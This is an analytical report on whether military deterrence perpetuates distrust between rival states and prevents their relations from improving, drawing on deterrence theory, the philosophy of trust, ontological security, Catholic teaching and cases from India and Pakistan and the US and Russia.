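# Does deterrence perpetuate distrust between adversaries, and does it prevent the relationship from changing?

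## What deterrence and distrust are, and the two claims at issue

Deterrence is the practice of preventing an action by making those considering it expect to lose more than they would gain. Between states, it usually takes the form of a threat that an attack will fail or bring retaliation. The idea is much older than nuclear weapons, but they made it central to strategic thought after 1945. Critics and defenders of deterrence have long disagreed about how the threat affects the relationship between the two sides. Critics argue that treating another state as a likely attacker prolongs the hostility between them, and some add that the two cannot be reconciled while the threat remains. Defenders answer that rivals can stay armed and still come to distrust each other less.

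India and Pakistan, which fought a short conflict in May 2025, are a current example. Pakistan's Foreign Office bases the country's missile programme on "credible minimum deterrence vis-à-vis India", according to Dawn's *FO rejects US intelligence chief’s claims about Pakistan missile threat* (2026). In October 2026 an Indian diplomat told a United Nations committee that India's forces are defensive and aimed at no particular state, but blamed Pakistan for a repeating cycle of provocation and denial, as ABP Live's *India Tells UN Nuclear Weapons Are Not ‘Routine Instruments Of Statecraft’* reported. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which estimates nuclear arsenals, judged that India may have deployed about 12 warheads, mostly linked to its submarines. A Pakistani spokesman said that Pakistan wanted no arms race but would go on deterring "any possible Indian aggression",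 according to ARY News' *Pakistan not surprised by India's nuclear warhead deployment* (2026). By October Khalid Kidwai, an adviser to Pakistan's nuclear command, was saying that Pakistan might review its own deployments. He took the submarine warheads as a reason to doubt India's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, but Indian Defense News' *Pakistan Signals Nuclear Review As India's Missile And Submarine Capabilities Expand* (2026) notes that many analysts see the submarines only as a means of retaliation.

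The United States and Russia have argued more symmetrically about nuclear testing, each giving the other's conduct as its reason. Vladimir Putin said in November 2025 that Russia would consider tests if the United States held them, according to Vanguard's *Russia considering resuming nuclear tests after Trump comments* (2025). Three months later, an American official quoted in Tandon's *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (2026) said that American tests would merely match secret explosions by Russia and China. Both countries deny the explosions. Russia's ambassador in Geneva replied that Washington would be entirely responsible for the consequences, according to HotNews.ro's *Rusia avertizează asupra unui „efect de domino”*. Either government could be right about the other, but each policy may still have become a reason for the other.

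### Deterrence and its kinds

Freedman (2021), in *Introduction*, defines deterrence as A persuading B not to take a particular action by convincing B that the losses would outweigh the gains. Freedman traces the idea to criminology, where Jeremy Bentham supposed that criminals weigh punishment against profit. Success therefore depends on B's perceptions, so a threat that B ignores has failed, whatever A meant by it. Deterrence differs from compellence, which is the attempt to force a rival to do something it is not yet doing.

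A state can deter an attack by punishment or by denial. Punishment means threatening penalties that reach beyond the place attacked, such as nuclear escalation or severe sanctions. Denial means putting enough force in the attacker's way to make success look unlikely. *Understanding Deterrence* (Mazarr, 2021) reports that most classic studies rate denial as more reliable. An aggressor may persuade itself that the defender won't carry out a threatened punishment, but it has little reason to doubt that troops in its path will resist.

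The political scientist Patrick Morgan distinguishes immediate from general deterrence, in definitions quoted in *Deterrence theory* (Quackenbush 2010). Deterrence is immediate when at least one side is seriously considering an attack and the other threatens retaliation to prevent it, as with the American warnings during the Berlin crises. It is general when opponents keep armed forces to regulate their relationship although neither is anywhere near attacking, as with American threats against the Soviet Union over several decades. The dispute about distrust is mainly about general deterrence, which lasts long enough to shape a relationship. Quackenbush treats every state's armed forces as a general deterrent against whoever might attack it. By that definition, nearly every state practises deterrence, even many that are friendly neighbours, so the critics' complaint makes more sense if it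 is limited to military postures that single out a rival.

The Indian submarines relate to the idea of a second-strike capability, which is a force that can survive a surprise attack on a country's nuclear weapons and retaliate. In the mid-1950s, analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, showed that a well-designed attack of this kind might leave a country unable to retaliate. Submarines became the usual way to provide a second-strike capability because they are hard to find.

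Goodpaster, Nelson and Deitchman (1997), in *Deterrence*, use the word much more broadly, to cover the whole range of activities that might avert harm to American interests, including trade, aid, arms control and efforts to reassure an adversary. Richard Garwin, in a dissent printed in a footnote, preferred to keep deterrence and reassurance separate. Garwin's usage is better for the present question. If reassurance counts as deterrence, then any policy that calms a rival is an example of deterrence improving relations, which answers the question by definition.

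### Distrust and the absence of trust

In this report, distrust means a settled expectation of ill will or bad faith, which is more than a lack of trust. Trust and distrust are "contraries rather than contradictories", a point that D'Cruz (2020), in *Trust and Distrust*, takes from the philosopher Trudy Govier. This means that one cannot both trust and distrust someone about the same thing, but can do neither. D'Cruz, for example, neither trusts nor distrusts university colleagues with financial planning, having no evidence about them either way. Two distant governments with few dealings and no history of broken promises may likewise neither trust nor distrust each other.

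Paul Faulkner argues that when trust has been the background to a relationship, losing it leaves distrust, with no neutral ground. D'Cruz replies that this describes only cases where trust is lost, and that even then the result can be agnosticism. For example, someone who learns that a partner never had a chance to behave badly may stop drawing conclusions from the partner's good record. This middle position matters a good deal for rival states, because their relationship can improve by moving from distrust to a wary agnosticism, without ever reaching trust.

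Katherine Hawley has done the most to distinguish distrust from merely deciding not to rely on someone. People who discover that they have wrongly distrusted a friend owe an apology, but they owe none if they merely didn't count on the friend for champagne. On Hawley's account, we distrust someone to do something when we believe they have a commitment to do it but don't rely on them to meet it. Kidwai's doubts fit this closely, since India has declared a commitment against first use and Kidwai questions whether anyone should count on it. The account has counterexamples, such as a financier who bets that borrowers will default. The financier believes the borrowers have a commitment to repay and doesn't rely on them to meet it, but hardly seems to distrust them. D'Cruz suggests that the account lacks a sense of threat and that distrust may be fundamentally a defensive stance, an idea that also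 applies rather well to states.

Hawley also points out that one can distrust a careless person who bears no ill will. The definition used here excludes such cases. During the Cold War, for example, strategists worried that a rogue order or a faulty warning system might start a war that neither side wanted. A government with only that worry doubts its rival's competence, and better warning systems might ease the worry without changing what either side thinks of the other's intentions.

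Most of this philosophy concerns individual people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* treats trust between people as the model that any account of trust in groups or institutions must draw on. A state's officials may disagree, so "India distrusts Pakistan" is shorthand for what Indian policymakers expect of Pakistan when they plan. With that caution, it is useful to apply to states the entry's observation that, past a certain point, the more someone monitors and constrains another person, the less they trust that person. A government that deters a rival is relying on the rival's fear of the consequences, so it does not trust the rival in that matter, though it does not necessarily distrust it.

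### Four things a critic may mean

The complaint that deterrence "depends on" or "breeds" distrust can mean that deterrence presupposes hostility, expresses it, causes it, or makes it persist. Each of these claims requires different evidence.

The claim that deterrence presupposes hostility is conceptual. Quackenbush writes that there is no deterrence between two states if neither seeks to alter the status quo, and quotes a list of deterrence theory's key elements that begins with "the assumption of a very severe conflict". Zagare's game-theoretic models in *Perfect Deterrence Theory* also need at least one Challenger, a player with a motive to upset the existing order. But a state may want change, such as a moved border, without ill will or bad faith, and keep every promise it makes. Deterrence also does not prolong hostility merely by presupposing it.

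A deterrent posture may also express hostility by showing a rival what the deterring state thinks of it. D'Cruz observes that, among people, revealed distrust insults the person distrusted and informs onlookers. Freedman sees a more respectable message in deterrence, that a state does not seek a fight but has some interests worth fighting for. One deployment can carry both messages, and we need evidence about the rival to know which it picks up.

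The causal charge is more serious. Mazarr says one drawback of threats is that they can deepen tensions with rivals "who may or may not have been intending to attack". Schaub (2009), in *When Is Deterrence Necessary?*, gives the example of Nikita Khrushchev, who placed nuclear missiles in Cuba in 1962 to deter an American attempt at regime change that he believed was coming. Schaub classes this as a serious error, that of deterring an adversary not inclined to act, which can be useless or even provocative. The usual explanation for the provocation is the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another less safe.

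If deterrence locks hostility in, the relationship cannot mend while the policy lasts. This could be true even if deterrence had created none of the hostility, for instance if it made an unsettled quarrel comfortable enough to leave alone. Freedman expects the reverse, though his expectation needs to be checked against history. In his view, most deterrence relationships begin in a crisis, and the threats and forces then stay in place until a return to crisis looks unlikely, which "should allow underlying political relations to improve". In a fully successful case, the would-be aggressor stops thinking of aggression as a serious option.

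### The two claims

The self-perpetuation claim is that a deterrence policy produces or preserves the distrust that its makers give as their reason for it. The foreclosure claim, which is stronger, is that the relationship cannot improve while the policy lasts. People who argue for self-perpetuation often write as if they had also established foreclosure.

Deterrence can perpetuate distrust without preventing the relationship from improving. Suppose distrust between two states could be measured in points, and that their deterrent postures add 2 points a year while trade, diplomacy and changes of leadership remove 5. Distrust then falls by 3 points a year, but would have fallen by 5 without the postures. Self-perpetuation is true here because deterrence preserves distrust that would otherwise have gone, but foreclosure is false because the relationship improves every year. If deterrence adds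 *a* and everything else removes *r*, self-perpetuation requires only that *a* > 0, while foreclosure requires that *r* ≤ *a* for as long as the policy lasts, whatever the two governments try.

In practice, *a* and *r* are unlikely to be independent. Threats may lower *r* by making conciliation look like weakness at home, but they may also raise it if a government that feels safe is more willing to risk conciliation. If that increase in *r* outweighed *a*, deterrence would reduce distrust on balance, and the self-perpetuation claim would also fail.

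### What evidence would bear on them

Foreclosure, taken strictly, is the easier claim to test, because one pair of rivals whose distrust clearly fell while their threats stayed in place would refute it. But a clear fall in distrust is hard to establish. On 19 November 2026, nine months after the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads had expired, the leaders of the United States, Russia and China promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable (Gulf News, *'No winners in nuclear war'*). Four days earlier, Russia's envoy in Vienna had repeated that Russia would respond if the United States or others resumed nuclear tests, according to RT's *Ульянов* (2026). Armed rivals can evidently talk and threaten in the same week. The talk would count against foreclosure only if it led to a change in what each expects of the other, visible in things like war plans, inspections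 accepted, or private assessments.

Self-perpetuation is harder to test, as is the milder view that deterrence makes improvement slow or unlikely. It would help to find archives showing that officials drew new hostile conclusions from a deployment, or a jump in distrust after a new weapon appeared when little else had changed. But to settle the matter, we would have to compare a rivalry with the same rivalry in the same years under another policy, such as India and Pakistan in 2026 without the submarines, and nobody can observe that.

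Comparing different pairs of states is a poor way to test whether deterrence causes distrust, because governments aim their deterrents at states they already distrust. Deterrence and distrust would appear together even if one had no effect on the other. Peaceful years don't prove that deterrence worked, either. Freedman asks whether the threatened state held back because of the threat, and adds, "Perhaps no hostile action was ever intended." Zagare quotes the political scientist Robert Jervis as saying that theorists who attribute peace to the balance of power and the cost of war cannot explain why the United States has not conquered Canada in the past hundred years.

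The choice of cases can also mislead. Quackenbush notes that a crisis calling for immediate deterrence arises only after general deterrence has failed, and research has focused on crises. Rivals whose threats have become routine have few crises, so a critic who argues from crises will mostly be looking at pairs of rivals whose distrust has lasted.

Whether deterrence adds to distrust also depends on what would have happened without the threat, and the alternative is not always a warmer relationship. Mazarr traces the wars over Korea in 1950 and Kuwait in 1990 partly to American reluctance to commit to a response beforehand, and wars leave plenty of distrust too. Dropping a threat might reassure a rival that never meant to attack, but it might tempt one that did. Which kind of rival a government faces is usually in dispute, and Morgan calls opponents' intentions "notoriously difficult to fathom".

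The report next covers the argument that deterrence needs an enemy, and how rivals misread defensive threats and continue to distrust each other through quiet years. It then covers the promises, reassurances and agreements that may reduce distrust between armed states, and the history of rivalries in which governments tried them.

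## The argument that deterrence needs an enemy

Critics have made this argument most forcefully against nuclear deterrence. A government that threatens to destroy another country has to explain the threat to its own citizens, and the easiest explanation is that the other country is dangerous and wicked. *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, written by the philosopher Jeff McMahan in 1983 and published in 1986, gives a short version of the argument. It argues that the United States would do better to give up its nuclear weapons unilaterally than to continue its existing policy, partly because that policy might well end in nuclear war. McMahan thought mutual fear and hatred were more likely than anything else to cause such a war.

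On this account, nuclear deterrence both stimulates fear and hatred and requires them. The argument has four steps:

1. Expanding an arsenal takes public support, so politicians frighten the public. McMahan cites Senator Arthur Vandenberg, who advised President Harry Truman to "scare the hell out of the country".
2. Even without such encouragement, people naturally fear and hate those who constantly threaten to incinerate them.
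3. People who threaten others with annihilation may need to hate them too, because it is easier on the conscience to threaten someone evil. McMahan's example is President Ronald Reagan, who in March 1983 called the Soviet Union "an evil empire".
4. These attitudes cannot relax much while the policy lasts.

Nobody has to act in bad faith for this to happen. Each population threatens the other and is threatened by it, so each has two reasons to hate the other. That hatred makes it easier to fund more weapons, which give the other side more to fear. McMahan also noticed that supporters of nuclear weapons usually emphasized the Soviet threat, although they could fairly have emphasized the horror of nuclear war and argued that the weapons prevented it. McMahan's explanation was that fear of nuclear destruction tends to turn people against the weapons. If so, a politician who wants a larger arsenal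 has good reason to keep the public's fear focused on the enemy.

If true, the steps about fear, hatred and conscience would support the self-perpetuation claim. The last step is close to the foreclosure claim, so it needs more support than the others.

### Hostility and its possibility

In *Reconsidering the Morality of Deterrence*, Steinbruner and Wigg-Stevenson (2012) distinguish the idea of deterrence from the way governments practise it. They describe a "presumption of intrinsic hostility", the belief that an opponent is inclined to attack for its own aggrandisement, whatever the other side does. Deterrence does not logically require this belief. Although a state has no reason to threaten a country that would never attack, the opponent it wants to deter may have rational grounds for resisting it.

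A deterrent threat presupposes only that an attack is possible. Suppose that an attack would do 1,000 units of damage to a country, and that a deterrent costing 5 units a year would certainly prevent it. The deterrent is worth having if the yearly chance of an attack without it is above 0.5 per cent. A government that puts the chance at 1 per cent therefore has reason to deter, even though it is 99 per cent confident that its rival would not attack anyway. In general, a deterrent is worth having if *pL* > *C*, where *p* is the chance of an attack without it, *L* is the loss from an attack and *C* is the cost of the deterrent. When the loss is as great as in a nuclear war, even a very small chance of attack is enough to justify a deterrent.

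This answers the conceptual charge, but it also means that better relations may never make the deterrent look unnecessary. A government that once put the chance of attack at 10 per cent and now puts it at 1 per cent trusts its rival's intentions far more, yet by the same calculation it should still keep the weapons. A deterrent can therefore outlast the distrust that led to it, so its survival does not prove that the distrust is undiminished. However, the calculation treats *p* as fixed, when the deterrent may itself raise it by making the rival more hostile.

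Steinbruner and Wigg-Stevenson think the presumption that an opponent is intrinsically hostile prevails in practice, and that the United States applies it more or less openly to Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. In their view, people who hold the presumption can simply assert it, while doubters face a burden of proof that they can't realistically meet. If the presumption is false, they argue, the measures taken to deter the opponent virtually oblige it to prepare a threat of its own, and so help to create the danger they were supposed to counter. This conclusion depends on the opponent's actual motives, which can't be determined from the concept of deterrence. Steinbruner and Wigg-Stevenson also present no survey of official statements, so their account of American practice is an informed judgement that others could dispute.

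Weapons alone do not make a state an enemy. Alexander Wendt observed in *Constructing International Politics* (1995) that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than 5 North Korean ones, because the British are friends of the Americans and the North Koreans are not. Ranking threats to the United States by number of warheads would put Britain and France, both American allies, far above North Korea. Wendt is a constructivist, one of a group of scholars who hold that the meaning of military force depends on what states have come to expect of each other.

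Critics of deterrence can accept the example, because Britain and France direct their deterrent threats at other countries, not at the United States. It shows that people need not fear a country merely because it could destroy them, but McMahan was writing about people whom another country was actually threatening. The example also shows that states can be friends without giving up large arsenals, though it leaves open the harder problem of how two states that do threaten each other might become friends.

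Wendt's account also gives some support to deterrence's critics. He argues that states that militarise will threaten others, who arm themselves in turn, and that security dilemmas are "effects of practice". Threatening a rival for forty years is a practice, but so is reassurance, and Wendt gives Soviet policy in the late 1980s as an example. In *The Constructivist Challenge to Structural Realism*, a review of a later book by Wendt, Copeland objects that Wendt neglects how uncertainty affects what states do. In the British case, this would mean that Washington is calm because it feels sure of London's intentions, and it can't feel so sure of Moscow's. The objection seems right as far as it goes, but it makes fear depend on what Americans know of another government's intentions, and governments can influence that.

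### Fear, hatred and conscience

The remaining steps in McMahan's argument are empirical. Politicians have frightened the public to win support for arms, but Vandenberg's advice is an awkward example because historians usually date it to 1947, when Truman was seeking aid for Greece and Turkey and the Soviet Union did not yet have a nuclear weapon. Fear of communism helped win support for many policies, and American leaders might have encouraged it without any policy of nuclear deterrence. To show that deterrence added to this fear, a critic would need to find that alarm rose when leaders needed votes for arms programmes and fell when they did not.

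McMahan's own essay casts some doubt on the claim that people naturally hate whoever threatens them. It opens with what McMahan calls a crude generalisation, that opponents of nuclear weapons tend to fear nuclear war more than they fear the Soviets, while supporters tend to fear the Soviets more. Both groups lived under the same Soviet missiles, so the threat made many people fear the war, or the weapons, without fearing the enemy equally. Fear is also different from distrust. Someone who believes the other side has missiles because it is frightened may be terrified of war and still think its leaders mean no harm.

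The point about conscience is more original, though McMahan says only that we "may" find it necessary to hate those whom we threaten. People who are prepared to kill millions would plausibly rather think the victims deserved it. But they could also live with the threat by believing that it will never be carried out, or by blaming the rival government and pitying its people. Reagan's phrase condemned a state and its ideology, and someone could agree with it while wishing ordinary Russians well.

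People can also try to limit what they threaten. In its pastoral letter *The Challenge of Peace* (1983), the US National Conference of Catholic Bishops accepted deterrence on conditions but ruled out any attack on centres of population, even in retaliation. A Catholic who followed the letter had no need to think of Soviet civilians as evil, because the deterrent was not supposed to threaten them. Steinbruner and Wigg-Stevenson would reply that actual war plans were nothing like this, since they estimate that carrying them out would cause tens of millions of immediate casualties. That is a serious objection to the bishops' distinction as a guide to policy, but citizens who accept the deterrent because they believe it spares civilians still do not need to hate those civilians, even if the belief is mistaken.

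Qualms about mass killing also have little to do with deterrence by denial, such as having enough troops and anti-tank weapons to stop an invasion. McMahan would have kept such defences. The argument therefore applies to threats of nuclear punishment and cannot show that every kind of deterrence needs a hated enemy.

### Thompson, Bateson and the fixing of tension

McMahan's claim that these attitudes cannot relax relied on the historian and peace campaigner E. P. Thompson, who wrote in 1982 that nuclear deterrence "fixes indefinitely the tension which makes the resolution of differences improbable". Thompson thought the tension would last indefinitely, but he called a settlement improbable, not impossible. He did not explain in that sentence how deterrence fixes the tension.

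Thompson had offered an explanation two years earlier in *Notes on Exterminism, The Last Stage of Civilization (Part 2)*, a 1980 essay that Verso reposted in 2016. He used the word "exterminism" for whatever in a society's economy, politics and ideology pushes it towards mass extermination. He compared it with imperialism, which had begun with rational economic motives and later acquired a momentum that no longer served anyone's interests. He thought the Cold War had similarly become self-generating. Its original causes were still present, but scientists, managers, officials and politicians now depended on the weapons programmes for their work.

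According to Thompson, ideology gave people in each bloc a reason to prepare for war, justified the privileges of the arms makers and helped to silence dissent. Rulers came to depend on a permanent sense of crisis until they knew no other way to govern. Thompson thought this dependence explained why both blocs were hostile to any third way. The reforming communist Alexander Dubček in Czechoslovakia and the elected socialist Salvador Allende in Chile were dangerous to the superpowers because their success would have suggested that nobody had to choose between the two camps.

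If Thompson is right, a settlement would threaten powerful people on both sides, and they would have reason to prevent it even if neither country wanted war. This explains lasting hostility better than popular hatred does, since institutions can go on working after feelings have cooled. But it also suggests that deterrence is as much a result of hostility as a cause. Rulers who need a crisis to govern could find one without nuclear weapons, and might do so if they had to give the weapons up.

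Thompson also expected the superpowers to collide within two decades, and thought that the arrival of American cruise missiles in western Europe in 1983 might be a point of no return. The missiles arrived on schedule, but the Cold War ended without the collision. Thompson had hoped that someone would refute his analysis, and his own historical account already included an exception. He wrote that around 1960 Khrushchev's erratic pursuit of détente (a relaxation of tension) and the growth of peace movements in the West had checked the drive towards war. If that could happen while both sides kept their bombs, the tension was not fixed, though it may still have been very hard to reduce.

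The essay also quotes a letter to the governing board of the University of California in which the social scientist Gregory Bateson compared deterrence to an addiction. Bateson argued that each threat postpones disaster for a while, but both sides grow stronger in the process, which makes the system less stable and any eventual war more destructive. He wrote that this cumulative change from one threat to the next "gives the system the quality of addiction". Meanwhile, he argued, frustrated aggression builds up until it spreads through whole cultures.

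Addicts typically need larger and larger doses, and they find it painful to stop. Nuclear arsenals also grew for much of the Cold War, so the comparison was apt then. But Steinbruner and Wigg-Stevenson put the number of nuclear weapons in the world at 70,000 at the height of the Cold War and 23,000 when they wrote in 2012. Arsenals had shrunk by about two-thirds while states continued to rely on deterrence. They also warn that destructive power has not fallen in proportion, and that cities are nearly as vulnerable as ever.

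Bateson's comparison with addiction fits the difficulty of stopping better. Steinbruner and Wigg-Stevenson found American and Russian practice "essentially unaltered" two decades after the Cold War, and the doctrine so entrenched that officials treated it as beyond serious doubt. But people can also be unable to stop taking something because they need it. Diabetics who depend on insulin become ill without it because it treats a disease they already have. Deterrence is like an addictive drug if it produces most of the danger it relieves, and like insulin if the danger would exist anyway. The analogy doesn't settle which is true, and that was the original dispute.

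### States attached to conflict

A more recent theory explains why rivals might cling to a conflict even if no powerful group profits from it. In *Ontological Security in World Politics*, the political scientist Jennifer Mitzen (2006) starts from the idea that people need both physical safety and ontological security, which is the sense of being a continuous self who knows what to expect and how to act. She takes this idea largely from the sociologist Anthony Giddens. Nobody can think about every possible danger at once, so people rely on routines, especially in their relationships, and become attached to them. They can become attached even to routines that are harmful or that they never wanted. Mitzen gives the example of an aspiring actor who waits tables. After ten years of failed auditions, he may have become attached to being a waiter, because that is the identity his daily routine sustains.

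Mitzen argues that something similar can happen to two states that each want only to be secure. Neither can be sure of the other, so both arm and compete. They never find out whether the other is benign, but they learn how it behaves, and this certainty is valuable because each knows what to plan for. Each also sees itself as seeking only security, while the rest of the world treats it as a competitor. Over time the role that others recognise replaces the private aspiration, as it did with the waiter. The states are then no longer in a true security dilemma, in which both would rather cooperate but don't dare. Mitzen writes that "on a deep level, they prefer conflict to cooperation."

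Some invented numbers show how much attachment this would take. Suppose that a benign state values mutual restraint at 4, arming while its rival holds back at 3, mutual arming at 2, and holding back while its rival arms at 1. If it thinks its rival will show restraint with probability *p*, then restraint is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) and arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is better when *p* is above 1/2. If the state also places an extra value *i* on mutual arming, because the familiar rivalry is part of its identity, it will hold back only when *p* is above (1 + *i*)/(2 + *i*). With *i* at 1, the threshold rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If *i* is above 2, the state prefers mutual arming to mutual restraint, and two such states would turn down even a guaranteed agreement to disarm together.

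A modest attachment would therefore make improvement harder, as the self-perpetuation claim requires, without preventing it. Foreclosure needs either a very strong attachment or some obstacle to learning that keeps *p* low whatever the rival does. Mitzen suggests that rigid routines can be such an obstacle. People, and by extension states, can hold to their routines reflexively, so that they can step back and revise them, or rigidly, so that any disruption feels threatening. Rigid states cannot take in evidence that a rival has changed. Mitzen supposes that states in long conflicts are usually rigid, and cites the failure of the Oslo peace process between Israelis and Palestinians, which relied on both sides learning from small steps.

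The weakest step in the argument is from persons to states. For individuals, Mitzen can point to experiments. When the sociologist Harold Garfinkel had students break social conventions at family dinners and on the subway, people first tried to make the odd behaviour seem normal, and then became upset. Mitzen offers three reasons for extending the idea to states. Scholars already assume that states seek physical survival, which is just as much a metaphor, since East Germany "died" without a single citizen dying. Citizens also depend on a stable national identity, so states act as if they needed one. And American leaders as different as John F. Kennedy and Ronald Reagan reacted to Soviet moves with similar distrust, which suggests a cause deeper than their personalities.

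But leaders may also have reacted alike because they faced the same Soviet Union, with the same forces in the middle of Europe, or because they took advice from the same departments. We would expect similar distrust over forty years if the states were attached to their rivalry, but also if the distrust was reasonable. Later scholars have also disputed the assumption that states in general seek ontological security. *States and ontological security* argues from historical examples that only polities that claim to be the main providers of ontological security seek it. Kinnvall and Mitzen (2020), in *Anxiety, fear, and ontological security in world politics*, write that research in the field has grown rapidly but seems to have reached an impasse.

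Mitzen acknowledges that the 2006 article does not test the concept it develops, but the article does propose a test. States with rigid routines would not be expected to debate what kind of state their rival is or to look for ways out of the conflict. The United States of the early 1980s does not seem fully rigid by this standard, since Americans were arguing fiercely about Soviet intentions. This evidence is only suggestive, because a public can be divided when its government is not.

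Mitzen's theory is also about competition in general. Deterrence is one routine through which states compete, and two rivals could be just as attached to border raids or propaganda. A state that simply dropped its deterrent might therefore not escape the rivalry, because it would lose a familiar way of dealing with its rival and might return to old habits at the first sign of danger. Mitzen recommends creating new routines, such as regular public meetings at which governments have to justify their actions in terms of shared aims. This advice doesn't require either side to disarm first.

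### Whether détente can become a habit too

If states become attached to whatever is familiar, they should be able to become attached to good relations. Mitzen says that states need ontological security in cooperative settings as well as hostile ones, and suggests that Europe's habit of consultation may have helped it build an identity that does not depend on danger. But the article leaves open whether cooperation creates attachment the way conflict does.

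States probably form an attachment to rivalry more easily than to détente. A state can keep up a competitive routine without trusting anyone, and by always arming it makes sure that its rival never catches it unprepared. Détente depends on the restraint of both sides, and one serious betrayal can end it. Mitzen also notes that old, concrete fears are easier to act on than new and untested hopes. But this second advantage comes from age, not hostility. After twenty years of détente, summits and inspections would be the familiar routine, and a return to confrontation would be untested. There is therefore no clear reason why an attachment to détente, once formed, should be weaker than one to rivalry.

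In the conference paper *Why the Cold War Practices of Deterrence are Still Prevalent* (2008), Amir Lupovici goes further and argues that deterrence itself can provide the better routine. Lupovici accepts Mitzen's account of how states become trapped, but thinks mutual deterrence offers one of the few ways out. Rivals who give up their conflict altogether risk losing their sense of who they are. But if they come to see themselves as deterring and deterred powers, they keep a stable role and are physically safer. Over time, Lupovici argues, this role replaced the older one of aggressive enemy.

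According to Lupovici, American academics had made deterrence attractive to policymakers by the early 1960s. From the middle of the decade, Soviet officials and scientists picked up the idea from American writing and meetings with Americans. Both governments built it into the arms agreements of 1972, especially the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted defences against missiles and so left each country open to retaliation. They had accepted mutual assured destruction, in which either side can destroy the other even after being attacked first.

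The best evidence in the paper is a change in how Soviet leaders used one phrase. In 1959 Khrushchev warned "the Imperialists" that attacking the socialist countries would be "tantamount to suicide". A decade or so later Vladimir Semenov, who led the Soviet delegation to the arms talks, used the same words about whichever side might start a war, so that what had been a threat to an enemy now described a danger both countries faced. Lupovici also cites Wendt's suggestion that states in this position may come to trust each other once each believes that the other does not want to swallow it up.

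This is almost the reverse of McMahan's argument, and the evidence raises problems for both. If deterrence prevented hatred from easing, it is hard to explain how the two governments came to talk about nuclear war as a common problem while they were aiming thousands of warheads at each other. But an American president was talking about an evil empire in 1983, which is hard to explain if the role of deterrer had replaced that of enemy by 1972. Scholars also disagree about how far Soviet thinking changed. Lupovici reports that some believe Moscow only adapted to parity and never accepted that its own vulnerability was desirable. The safest reading is that deterrence is compatible with more than one view of a rival, and that a view that has improved can get worse again.

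Lupovici also sees a danger in the new identity, which gives the critics some support. A deterrer by definition needs someone to deter, just as a creditor needs a debtor. That does not mean the other party must be wicked, but a state that prizes the role may keep looking for someone to deter. On Lupovici's interpretation, the United States was disturbed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 partly because it seemed unable to deter al-Qaeda as it had deterred the Soviet Union, and this threat to its identity helps to explain why it went to war. Israelis in the 1990s argued against leaving Lebanon because withdrawal would weaken Israel's deterrent posture. In such cases deterrence has become something to protect for its own sake. However, this is hard to distinguish from an ordinary calculation that looking weak invites attack, since officials would make the same arguments in either case.

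### Accepting deterrence for the time being

The Catholic Church has tried to take the critics' complaint seriously without demanding that governments disarm at once. In June 1982 Pope John Paul II told the United Nations that deterrence based on balance could still be morally acceptable as a step towards progressive disarmament, though not as an end in itself. The American bishops adopted this position the following year, announcing a "strictly conditional moral acceptance" of deterrence. They called it a transitional strategy that only a resolute pursuit of arms control and disarmament could justify. They said it could not be a long-term basis for peace because, as Pope John XXIII had taught, true peace depends on mutual trust, not equality of arms.

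The position makes sense only if the foreclosure claim is false. Progressive disarmament requires rivals to negotiate, keep their agreements and gradually become less afraid while they still have weapons pointed at each other. If Thompson were right that deterrence fixes the tension indefinitely, the bishops' condition would be impossible to meet. The bishops evidently thought that the relationship could improve under deterrence, but only if governments made an effort.

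The bishops also wanted a way to tell whether governments were making that effort. Their criteria, as Catholic Review quotes the letter, "require continual public scrutiny of what our government proposes to do with the deterrent". In 1993 they restated the conditions in the USCCB's *Excerpts on Building Cooperative Security Special Problems from the Harvest of Justice*. Deterrence had to be limited to preventing others from using nuclear weapons, aim at sufficiency and not superiority, and serve as a step towards disarmament. The bishops acknowledged disagreement about whether the judgement of 1983 still held. Steinbruner and Wigg-Stevenson criticise them for setting no time limit. The criticism is fair, because a transition without a deadline is easy to confuse with a permanent arrangement.

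An article in the Catholic magazine America, marking thirty years since the letter, concluded that the nuclear powers had institutionalised deterrence when they should have been moving towards disarmament. That suggests that the governments were not acting in good faith, and it gives some support to the view that deterrence entrenches itself. It is weaker evidence about distrust, because a government may keep its weapons out of fear of its present rival, fear of a future one, a desire for status, or a wish to protect work at its shipyards and laboratories. The number of weapons also fell a long way in those thirty years, so the bishops' supporters could say that the transition had stalled rather than proved impossible.

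Recent papal statements have been more critical of deterrence. *Message of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV for the LIX World Day*, published in December 2025 for the Church's day of peace on 1 January 2026, describes deterrence as based on irrational relations between countries, in which "fear and domination by force" have replaced law, justice and trust. The Vatican's *Theme of the Message for World Day of Peace 2026* calls for an "unarmed and disarming" peace that can open hearts and create mutual trust. Newsday (2025) reported the message as an attack on the "irrationality" of nuclear deterrence itself, but Leo called the relations on which deterrence is based irrational. A government could agree that its relations with a rival are built on fear and still doubt that giving up its own weapons first would make either side less afraid.

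## How a defensive threat comes to be read as aggression

Two governments can come to fear each other even if both want only to be left alone. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950. In a passage Charles Glaser quotes in *Fear Factor* (Foreign Affairs, 2024), Herz wrote that states acquire power to escape the power of others, which makes the others less secure and compels them to prepare for the worst. His argument explains why such states arm, but not why they come to think badly of each other.

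### The security dilemma

Jervis (1978) points out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that private citizens can usually protect themselves without alarming anyone but criminals, for example by putting bars on their windows or avoiding dark streets. But Britain before 1914 needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and the same navy could raid any country's coast, stop its trade and cut off its colonies.

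When Germany began to build a powerful fleet, the British Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain. Grey thought Germany ran no such risk, since "no naval victory could bring us any nearer to Berlin". Jervis calls the British position half correct. Germany did build its navy against Britain, but the British often overlooked that their own fleet could hold German colonies and trade hostage in any quarrel.

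Jervis compares the dilemma to Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. Every hunter would most like the group to catch a stag, but a hunter who suspects that someone else will run off after a rabbit does better to chase one too. Similarly, two states may both prefer to disarm, but each does better to stay armed if it suspects the other will. Even a state that trusts its rival's present leaders cannot be sure of their successors.

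Sometimes officials don't consider the outcome that would suit both sides. In 1903 a British army memorandum discussed building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and it favoured building. Jervis points out that it never mentioned the possibility that neither would build.

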